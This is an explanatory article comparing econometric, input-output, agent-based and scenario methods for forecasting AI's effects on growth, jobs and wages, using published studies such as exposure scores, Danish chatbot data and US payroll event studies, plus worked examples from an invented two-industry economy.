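# Forecasting the economic effects of AI: econometrics, input-output analysis, agent-based models and scenario planning compared

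## What has to be forecast, and the methods in use

Forecasting the economic effects of artificial intelligence means estimating how AI will change a country's output, jobs and pay. Economists in universities, central banks, budget offices, commercial banks and AI companies publish such estimates. Governments need them because tax revenue, pension costs and spending on the unemployed depend on how fast the economy grows and who receives the income. The methods include statistical analysis of past data, computer simulation and surveys of experts. Forecasts for the next decade or so range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year.

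Most of these forecasts concern the same few quantities. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces, and economists usually mean real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the labour and capital used to make it, so a firm that buys more machines can raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP. Employment is the number of people with jobs. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job, so a displaced worker who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed and instead lowers labour force participation.

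Wages and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, need to be forecast separately from growth. If GDP rises by 10% while the labour share falls from 60% to 54%, the total that workers receive falls by 1%.

### From what AI can do to what the economy produces

Each of these figures depends on a chain of steps: what the AI can do, how widely firms and workers adopt it, how much it saves on each task, how firms, workers and buyers respond, and how these effects add up. Every method has to model each step or make an assumption about it.

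Lee (2026), in the position paper *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, distinguishes AI's capability, meaning the tasks it can perform at a given quality and cost, from its adoption, meaning the tasks it performs in practice. Costs, regulation, poor data, managers' beliefs and workers' reluctance all keep adoption below capability. The gap is currently wide. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, cite the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier-Stokes problem, a prize problem in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. They also find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its economy-wide effects on employment and productivity are still small. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, says in NPR's *A new Anthropic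 model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

The saving on each task is the best-measured step. Researchers have given AI tools to customer-support staff, consultants, programmers and writers, then compared their work with that of people without the tools. Lee notes that such experiments give credible local results but little guidance on how fast the tools will spread or how that will affect the wider economy.

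Firms, workers and consumers then react. A firm can use AI to automate a task, so that no person does it, or to augment a worker, who does the same task faster. It can keep its output and cut staff, or cut its prices and sell more. How much more it sells depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily buyers or producers replace one input, task or good with another when relative prices change. Displaced workers look for other jobs, which some find quickly and others do not. Spending also shifts. If AI makes software cheap and leaves nursing as it was, nursing may take up a growing share of what people spend, and slow progress in nursing then reduces overall growth by more. This drag on growth from slow-improving industries is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

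In partial equilibrium analysis, economists study these reactions in one market while holding the rest of the economy fixed. In general equilibrium analysis, they let all prices, wages and quantities adjust to one another. The choice matters a good deal for AI because when firms save on wages, households lose income, and those households are also the firms' customers.

### Exposure scores

Many forecasts measure AI's capability with an exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it.

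Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt confident about. An occupation was labelled 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They then described all 702 occupations in their data by nine O\*NET ratings, chosen to represent the abilities they thought hardest to automate: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. A statistical classifier trained on the 70 labelled occupations used these ratings to estimate the probability that each of the 702 would be labelled 1. Occupations with a probability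 above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment.

Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on half of the labels and tested it on the other half. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forecasters rightly value such out-of-sample tests, which check a model against data not used to build it. But the held-back labels here were judgements by the same people, so the test showed only that their judgements were consistent, not that they were right about the future. Frey and Osborne themselves wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

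A decade later Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks where Frey and Osborne had rated whole jobs. Their subject was large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and their material was 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of the time, sorted the work into three classes:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality of the result.
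- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone cannot do this, but software built on top of it could.

An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks in these classes, and it has three versions. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the middle one adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the highest counts both in full. A hypothetical job with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0, would score 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The result depends on the weight given to E2 tasks, which need software that may not exist yet.

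The published results are just as sensitive to the version used. Under the middle version, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Based on the human ratings, the share with at least half exposed ranges from 3% under the lowest version to 49% under the highest.

The two scores also differ on who is exposed. Frey and Osborne found the risk concentrated in low-wage work, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rises with wages and is strongly linked to writing and programming skills. A score depends on the technology its makers had in mind. The 2023 ratings started from models that are now more than three years old, and the raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated. Eloundou and colleagues concede that barbers, oddly, receive a fairly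 high exposure score.

The 2023 exposure score does not measure adoption or job loss. It cannot be used to tell whether or when a firm will pay for the software, change its routines and accept the legal risk. By definition, it also does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. An occupation with a high score could therefore end up with more jobs, fewer jobs, or the same number of jobs involving different work.

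### How far apart the forecasts lie

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects growth estimates published since March 2023. The lowest, published by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in April 2024, is about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated an average of 0.15 points a year. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated about 1.5 points a year. At the high end, Korinek and Suh in March 2024 simulated an economy in which AI can do all work within twenty years, and found growth of about 18% a year. In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI published a model in which world output grows 30% a year by 2035.

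Official forecasters have stayed near the bottom of this range. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, allowed for an AI boost of roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026).

The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, Goldman's is for labour productivity and Epoch AI's is for gross world product. Goldman's ten-year period also starts only once adoption is widespread. But the difference in units explains little of a gap of several hundredfold. For example, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in their own 2024 estimate, multiply a TFP gain by only about 1.5 to convert it into a labour productivity gain.

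Assumptions account for far more of the difference between forecasts. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel, who used the same formula. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI can affect three times as large a share of the economy, that about twice as much of the affected work is worth automating, and that the saving is 50% larger. None of these differences is extreme on its own, but multiplied together they produce a gain about ten times as large, 6.8% over ten years against 0.66%.

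The very high forecasts require more than generous inputs to this formula. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the whole spread of forecasts to three disputes: whether AI will master work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success, whether regulation, liability and inertia will delay its use, and whether it can automate research itself. The dispute over research matters most for the highest forecasts because, unlike a one-off saving on office work, AI that produces ideas for better AI and better machines can make growth self-reinforcing.

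Forecasters who agree about the technology can still disagree about its economic effects. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. In the expert survey that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, most of the disagreement likewise comes from differing views on what capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from differing views on how soon such AI will arrive. The choice of method therefore matters most in the later steps of the chain, the reactions and the adding up.

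### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Published numbers about AI also differ in how much their authors claim for them. A forecast in the strict sense states what its author expects to happen, all things considered. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It gives roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%, a wide range for a year that had already begun. Even this forecast is conditional, because it assumes that current laws generally stay as they are.

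A conditional forecast is what its author expects if something else happens, such as rapid progress in AI. To turn it into an ordinary forecast, someone has to estimate how likely that condition is. Suppose an economist expects growth of 4% a year with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4%. Reporting the 4% without its condition would overstate the economist's overall forecast by two thirds.

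A scenario describes what could follow from a set of assumptions, and it need not include a probability. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that they attach no probabilities to theirs. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use scenarios because they regard the nature, timing and size of AI's effects as highly uncertain. They examine what different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher share of income for owners of capital would mean for federal debt and policy.

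Epoch AI's model produces 30% growth under some reasonable settings, which is a weaker claim than predicting such growth. Cunningham records that Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not personally expect growth that fast in the United States over the next ten years.

### The methods

Econometrics is the statistical analysis of economic data. Economists use it to compare workers or firms that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, or to project past trends forward. Comparing groups misses economy-wide effects that reach both, such as a general rise in incomes, because subtracting one group's outcomes from the other's cancels them out. This is known as the missing intercept problem.

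Acemoglu estimates the gain from AI for the whole economy by adding up savings on tasks. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the share of that work worth automating and by the saving on each task.

Input-output analysis uses tables of purchases between industries. Economists use these tables to calculate technical coefficients, the amount of one industry's product needed to make one unit of another's. They can then combine the coefficients with final demand (what households, government, investors and foreigners buy) to calculate how much every industry must produce and how many workers that takes. Equilibrium models start from the same tables but let prices, wages and purchases adjust.

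Agent-based models replace the equations for whole markets with simulated people, firms or banks, called agents, that follow programmed rules of behaviour. (These are unrelated to AI agents such as coding assistants.) The models are useful because they can produce emergent effects, which are outcomes that arise from many interactions and are not written into any single agent's rules. For example, if each firm lays off staff when its sales fall, the people laid off buy less from other firms, which then lay off staff too, and the result is a slump that no firm intended.

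Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask what a government or firm would need to do in each. Other researchers ask experts for probabilities, or run scenarios through an economic model to calculate growth, wages and unemployment.

Forecasters who use quantitative methods have to choose numerical values for their models. They can estimate these values statistically from data, or calibrate them by taking values from other studies or picking values that make the model match chosen facts. For AI there is often little data to estimate from, because the changes being forecast have mostly not happened yet, so forecasts depend heavily on calibration and judgement.

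### A small invented economy

An invented economy with two industries makes it easier to see how each method models the same AI shock. A shock is a change that the economist imposes on a model from outside.

| | Output | Workers | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | $200bn | 1.2 million | $72bn |
| All other industries | $400bn | 1.8 million | $108bn |
| Whole economy | $600bn | 3.0 million | $180bn |

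Every worker earns $60,000 a year. Total output is $600bn, but half of it is products that firms buy from one another and use up in production. GDP leaves these out to avoid counting them twice, so it is $300bn. Wages are $180bn, or 60% of GDP, which is the labour share. The remaining $120bn goes to the owners of capital.

AI now cuts the labour needed per unit of business services by 25%, net of its own cost. This figure combines the first three steps of the chain. AI could produce the same 25% cut by halving the labour on half of the work in every firm or on all of the work in half of the firms, though the two cases would look quite different to a worker.

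Before the shock, it took six workers to produce $1m of business services, and afterwards it takes four and a half to produce the same quantity. If customers buy the same amount as before, 900,000 people can do the work of 1.2 million, and the industry saves $18bn a year in wages. For all 1.2 million to keep their jobs, the industry would have to sell a third more than it did. How close it comes depends on how far prices fall, how buyers respond and what happens to the income of the 300,000 workers no longer needed.

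## Econometrics: comparing groups more and less exposed to AI

To measure AI's effect on jobs from data, economists need to estimate what would have happened without AI. They usually base this estimate on a comparison group. If employment falls by 5% in exposed occupations and rises by 2% in the rest, and would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups, AI accounts for the gap of 7 percentage points.

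With many occupations, firms or regions to compare, they use a regression, a calculation that finds the line that best fits a set of data points. In its simplest form the line is

change in employment = a + b × exposure + e

The intercept, a, is the predicted change for a group with no exposure. The slope, b, is the extra change associated with each additional unit of exposure, and e is the difference between a group's actual and predicted change. The slope measures a causal effect only if, without AI, the more exposed groups would have changed by the same amount as the less exposed ones. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so economists look for comparisons in which this assumption is plausible, and then for evidence against it.

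### Difference-in-differences: chatbot users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 Danish occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

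Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar non-users at workplaces without such encouragement, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Better-paid people were more likely to take up chatbots, so a simple comparison of pay in 2024 would have made this existing gap look like an effect of chatbots.

Difference-in-differences removes gaps of this kind by comparing changes instead of levels:

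Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + β × A(i) × After(t) + e(i,t)

Here Y(i,t) is the pay of worker i in month t. The constant α(i) accounts for everything about a worker that stays the same, such as talent or schooling, and λ(t) accounts for whatever affects all workers at once in a given month. A(i) is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for others, and After(t) is 1 once chatbots are available. The result, β, is the average change in pay for users minus the average change for non-users. If users' pay rises by 6% and non-users' by 5%, β is 1 percentage point.

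The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without chatbots, the pay of both groups would have changed at the same rate. If users were already on faster career tracks, the worker constants do not correct for the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compare people within the same occupation, adjust for age, sex and experience, and allow users a separate pay trend. They also repeat the analysis using only the differences in chatbot use that come from employers' policies, which are less related to any one worker's prospects.

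The study finds no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its margins of error rule out average effects above 2%. The same holds for people who use chatbots daily and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. The first version of the study reached the same conclusion with a tighter bound, ruling out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025).

Humlum and Vestergaard apply the same method to workplaces. About 43% of them encourage chatbot use, and total hours have changed no differently there than elsewhere. Early-career employment has fallen in several of the exposed Danish occupations, but just as much at workplaces that do not encourage chatbots. The largest decline within the margin of error is a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs at workplaces that encourage chatbots. That would lower the overall share by only 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points,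 compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points.

### Event studies: young workers in the United States

An event study replaces the single before-and-after comparison with a separate estimate for every month:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + Σ β(k) × A(i) × [t = k] + e(i,t)

The term [t = k] is 1 in month k and 0 in all others, and the sum leaves out one base month, usually the last before the event. Each β(k) is the gap between the groups in month k minus the gap in the base month. If the estimates for the months before the event are close to zero, the groups were moving together, which makes the parallel trends assumption more believable. This does not prove the assumption, because something else could have separated the groups at the same time as the event.

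*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study to apply this design to AI. It uses data from ADP, a US payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by the middle version of the 2023 exposure score and tracks employment by age within each group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from young people leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate.

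The month-by-month estimates, which use a smaller set of firms observed since 2018, leave more doubt about the cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office work held up better in the pandemic. It returned to its old level by late 2022 and has since dropped about 17 points below it. The two groups were therefore not moving in parallel before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call their results descriptive and not causal, reply that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level. That is a good argument against the boom as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other causes that began around 2022.

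They also compare jobs inside the same firm:

log E[N(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

N(f,q,t) is the number of people whom firm f employs in exposure group q in month t, and E[ ] is its expected value. The firm-by-month constant, β(f,t), absorbs anything that affects the whole firm, such as a lost contract or more expensive credit. γ(q,t) is the remaining change in the firm's exposed jobs relative to its least exposed ones. For workers aged 22 to 25, the estimated decline is about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the next, well below the headline 19%.

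Earlier versions of the study led with within-firm estimates of 13% on data to July 2025 and 16% on data to September 2025. Comparing these with the current 19% makes the deterioration look faster than it was. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the within-firm estimates shifted more than the simple gap when they improved their data processing, which is a reason to treat those estimates with some care.

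### An event study of AI agents

ChatGPT's release is an awkward event to study because it came shortly after a sharp rise in interest rates and at the end of the pandemic. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Claude Code 2.0 is a tool for agentic AI, which carries out work in several steps and operates other software along the way.

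They measure exposure from share prices. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, supplied data on how much text the models processed each week and how much of it was agentic. Borri and colleagues regress each listed firm's weekly share returns on the growth of agentic use, holding the overall stock market constant, over 26 weeks. The slope for each firm is its exposure. They then fix these exposures just before the release and estimate

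g(i,h) = a(h) + θ(h) × exposure(i) + controls + u(i,h)

where g(i,h) is the growth in firm i's monthly job postings from July–September 2025 to the h months after the release. The controls include the firm's industry, size and recent performance.

Over six months, postings grew 4.73% less for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ) of exposure. With exposure to AI in general held constant, the figure is 4.15%, or about 82 of the 2,006 postings an average firm in the sample publishes in six months. The decline came from non-senior jobs, while the estimate for senior jobs was close to zero. Advertised wages did not fall.

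The slope is causal only if postings at firms with high and low exposure would have grown at the same rate had Claude Code 2.0 never appeared. The estimates for the 21 months before the release are all statistically indistinguishable from zero, so this event study passes the test that the payroll study fails. Its measure of exposure is weaker. It relies on only 26 weekly returns, which reflect how investors traded a firm's shares rather than how the firm uses AI. Borri and colleagues checked the measure against company reports and found a real but loose link. A firm one standard deviation more exposed was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the following six months, against an average of 5.5%.

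Job postings also don't always lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them.

### Why the findings differ

The American studies find damage to entry-level work while the Danish study finds almost none, partly because they compare different things. Humlum and Vestergaard also find fewer young people in exposed occupations, but they do not find a larger fall at workplaces that adopted chatbots. This could mean that AI is not the cause, or that employers stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had adopted it. It could also mean that the comparison is too blurred to detect an effect, because about 40% of workers at Danish workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training have used chatbots at work anyway.

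Comparing adopters with non-adopters is also difficult because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Lee points out that firms deploy it where they expect the highest returns, and that a shortage of workers can prompt them to invest in it. A firm that adopts AI because it cannot find staff may well keep hiring as fast as it can, which would hide any job losses from AI. Exposure scores avoid this problem because they do not depend on any firm's decision, but they do not measure adoption.

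The studies also differ in the outcomes they measure and the people they cover. The Danish pay estimates cover people who held jobs in the exposed occupations in June 2024, so they exclude graduates who were not hired. The three studies agree on pay, with Brynjolfsson and colleagues also finding little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs. This may be because wages are slow to adjust.

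The Danish records also stop in December 2024. Agentic use made up 0.3% of the text OpenRouter handled in January 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the economy, but the Danish result is evidence about chatbots, not agents. Timing does not fully explain the difference between the Danish and American results, because the gap among young Americans in the payroll data was already about 13 points by 2024.

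Much of the debate over the payroll study concerns other causes that could have affected the same occupations. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested one such cause, the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adding each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates to the regression. For workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, the sensitivities come from data before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may be a poor guide to how higher rates affected office work.

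Controlling for education makes far more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only marginally significant. This smaller figure is better if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better.

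Remote work is a third possible explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same procedure as closely as they could on payroll data and still found the link, so the result seems to depend on the choice of data.

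The payroll data may also exaggerate the gap nationwide. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and exposed occupations are overrepresented among their staff. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 is about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may account for some of this. The evidence for a real fall in young people's office jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a 19% fall across the economy.

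Researchers have not even settled on how to measure exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results from several occupational scores. Borri and colleagues find that such scores do little to predict a firm's job postings after controlling for the firm's other characteristics, while their measure based on share prices does predict them. Results also depend on how people use AI. In the payroll data, employment fell among young people in occupations where workers mainly delegate tasks to the AI model Claude, but not where they mainly use it for help and advice.

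### Shift-share designs: the robot study

Economists faced most of these problems earlier, when studying industrial robots. Between 1993 and 2007, US firms added about one robot per thousand workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect of these robots by comparing commuting zones, areas where people both live and work.

They could not simply compare places that had many robots with places that had few, because local conditions such as high wages might have led firms both to buy robots and to cut staff. Instead they calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

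exposure(c) = Σ share(c,i) × robots(i)

The share is the part of area c's employment in industry i before the robots arrived, and robots(i) is the increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry as a whole. The sum runs over 19 industries. Suppose carmakers add 50 robots per thousand workers. An area with a tenth of its workers in car making then gets 0.1 × 50 = 5 from that industry, whatever its own factories did. Economists call this a shift-share design, since it combines an industry-wide shift with local shares. The second step is the familiar regression:

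change in employment rate(c) = a + b × exposure(c) + controls + e(c)

For b to be causal, areas with robot-using industries must not have suffered other shocks at the same time. This is a demanding assumption for the 1990s and 2000s, when American manufacturing also faced competition from China. To exclude purely American causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the spread of robots by industry in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They also showed that exposed areas had not followed different trends from other areas between 1970 and 1990, and that the results did not depend on the car industry, which had 38% of all robots. The European data would not remove the bias from a shock that hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States, and they tested for several such shocks.

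"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to an area with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and construction that disappeared because factory workers had less to spend.

A similar study of AI is harder because, as Lee notes, people can count robots and sort them by function, whereas AI is general-purpose software whose use shifts from task to task. Researchers have to use exposure scores or usage data instead of robot counts.

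### The missing intercept

The robot estimate compares areas with one that had no exposure, so it leaves out any effect that robots had on all areas alike. The invented economy shows how large the resulting error can be.

In this example, the country's 3 million workers are divided equally between two regions, East and West. In East, 60% of workers are in business services, compared with 20% in West. AI removes a quarter of those jobs in each region. It also makes business services cheaper, and customers across the country spend what they save, which creates 90,000 jobs in each region.

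| | East | West | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the shock | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share in business services | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Jobs lost to AI | 225,000 | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| Jobs added by new spending | 90,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Net change in jobs | −135,000 | +15,000 | −120,000 |
| Net change in % | −9% | +1% | −4% |

An economist who sees only the net changes in employment regresses them on exposure to AI. East is 40 percentage points more exposed and its employment growth is 10 points lower, so the slope is −10/40 = −0.25. Multiplying this by the average exposure of 40% gives a 10% fall in employment, or 300,000 jobs. The true net loss is 120,000. The slope correctly estimates the difference AI made between the regions, but it misses the 180,000 new jobs because they arrived equally in both.

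The new jobs do appear in the intercept. The line through the two points is

change in employment = 6% − 0.25 × exposure

and 6% is exactly 90,000 out of 1.5 million. With real data, however, the intercept also contains population growth, interest rates, government spending and everything else that affected the whole country. If employment would have grown by 3% without AI, the intercept would be 9%, and the comparison of regions would give no way to tell which 6 points came from AI.

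The slope can also understate job losses. Suppose AI creates no new spending, and laid-off workers cut back so much on goods from all over the country that each region loses another 30,000 jobs. Employment then falls by 17% in East and 7% in West. The slope is still −0.25 and still implies 300,000 lost jobs, but the true loss is now 360,000.

The published AI estimates have the same limitation. Borri and colleagues measure exposure relative to the average firm, so their 4.73% is a difference between firms and cannot be scaled up to a national loss of postings. In the payroll study, young people who would once have gone into exposed jobs may have taken less exposed ones. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, showed that by October 2026 employment of home health aides had grown most in the youngest age group. If displaced young people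 account for all of the 10% growth in less exposed jobs, AI's effect on exposed jobs is the 11% fall, not the 19% gap between the two groups. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%.

### How researchers try to recover the missing part

Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate two benefits that the local comparison leaves out. When robots make cars cheaper in one place, buyers everywhere benefit, and the owners of the capital, who may live anywhere, receive more income. With both effects included, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.39 in the local estimate, and wages by 0.42%, compared with 0.77%. The loss per robot falls from six jobs to 3.3. The size of this correction depends on the model's assumptions about trade and demand. The 2017 working-paper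 version of *Robots and Jobs* gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for the fall in employment.

Researchers can also compare larger units. If a firm that adopts AI takes customers from its neighbour, the neighbour's loss adds to the measured benefit of adoption in a comparison of firms, but the gain and loss cancel out in a comparison of whole occupations or regions. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers, then workplaces, then occupations, and find that the 11 occupations they study together kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. However, there are fewer large units to compare, so estimates are less precise, and a steady share is also consistent with AI having raised or lowered employment everywhere.

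They add two checks. In their model of the labour market, AI adoption affects non-adopters only by changing what adopters earn or whom they hire. Since they find no such changes, they conclude that the effects on everyone else must be small. They also asked people directly, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have earned, but more than one in 200 would probably have noticed a large effect. These checks work well for effects that spread from adopting firms. They are less able to detect a general hiring freeze in anticipation of AI, because it would begin at both adopters and non-adopters and leave no difference between them.

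A corrected estimate still describes the past. To forecast with it, an economist multiplies the slope by expected future exposure, assuming that the slope will stay the same. This is a strong assumption for AI. In the invented economy, exposure is the share of workers in business services. If better AI removed half of those jobs instead of a quarter, exposure would still be 60% in East and 20% in West, but the slope would double to −0.5.

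## Econometrics: projecting from past trends

Econometricians usually predict a country's growth or unemployment by finding patterns in its past and assuming they will continue, since comparisons between exposed and unexposed groups do not give a forecast for a whole economy.

### Vector autoregressions

The standard tool for this is the vector autoregression (VAR), which the economist Christopher Sims proposed for macroeconomics in 1980. It predicts each variable from its own past values and the past values of all the others:

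y(t) = c + A(1) y(t−1) + … + A(p) y(t−p) + e(t)

Here y(t) is a list of variables in period t, such as growth and unemployment, and c is a list of constants. Each A is a table of coefficients, p is the number of past periods used, and e(t) is the part of each variable that the past does not predict. The forecaster estimates each variable's equation by ordinary regression.

Suppose that past data for the invented economy give these equations for annual growth, g, and the unemployment rate, u, both in per cent:

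g(t) = 0.2 + 0.4 g(t−1) + 0.2 u(t−1)

u(t) = 1.4 − 0.2 g(t−1) + 0.8 u(t−1)

If growth is 0% this year and unemployment is 6%, the forecast for next year is 0.2 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.4% growth and 1.4 − 0 + 4.8 = 6.2% unemployment. To forecast the year after, the forecaster puts these results back into the equations, which gives 2.0% growth and 6.1% unemployment. If the forecaster keeps repeating this step, the forecasts eventually settle at 2% growth and 5% unemployment.

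VARs work well over short horizons, and forecasters can measure how well. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, built one for US inflation, unemployment and interest rates, using the previous four quarters of each. For every quarter from 1985 to 2000, they estimated the model only on data up to that point and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They did the same for a model that used only each variable's own past and for a forecast of no change. The typical errors for the unemployment rate, in percentage points, were:

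| Forecast horizon | No change | Own past only | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 4 quarters | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 8 quarters | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The VAR's advantage was not universal. For inflation over eight quarters, all three methods had the same error.

A VAR cannot forecast the effects of a technology that is absent from its data. Suppose growth in the invented economy is 2% and unemployment 5% when AI puts 300,000 of the 3 million workers out of work within a year, raising unemployment to about 14.5%. The equations would not have predicted this. Afterwards, they would forecast the same recovery as after an ordinary recession, with growth of 3.9% the next year and unemployment down to 7% within five years. That forecast is correct only if people displaced by AI find work as quickly as people laid off in past recessions. The forecaster could add AI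 use as a third variable, but would have to estimate its effect from a few years in which AI use was low.

Even with plenty of data, a vector autoregression (VAR) does not show what causes what. To estimate the effect of a surprise one-point rise in interest rates with a VAR, Stock and Watson had to assume how the Federal Reserve sets rates. If the Fed reacts to past inflation and unemployment, the rise adds about 0.2 points to unemployment, mostly in the third year. If the Fed reacts to forecasts of them, the rise adds 0.5 points within a year. Forty years of interest-rate data did not show which assumption was right, and the data on AI cover a far shorter period.

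### The Lucas critique and structural breaks

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past data may not hold after a change of policy, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and so do the coefficients that describe it. The classic example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. If a government accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. Lucas concluded that a model can forecast well in the short run and still be useless for judging a new policy.

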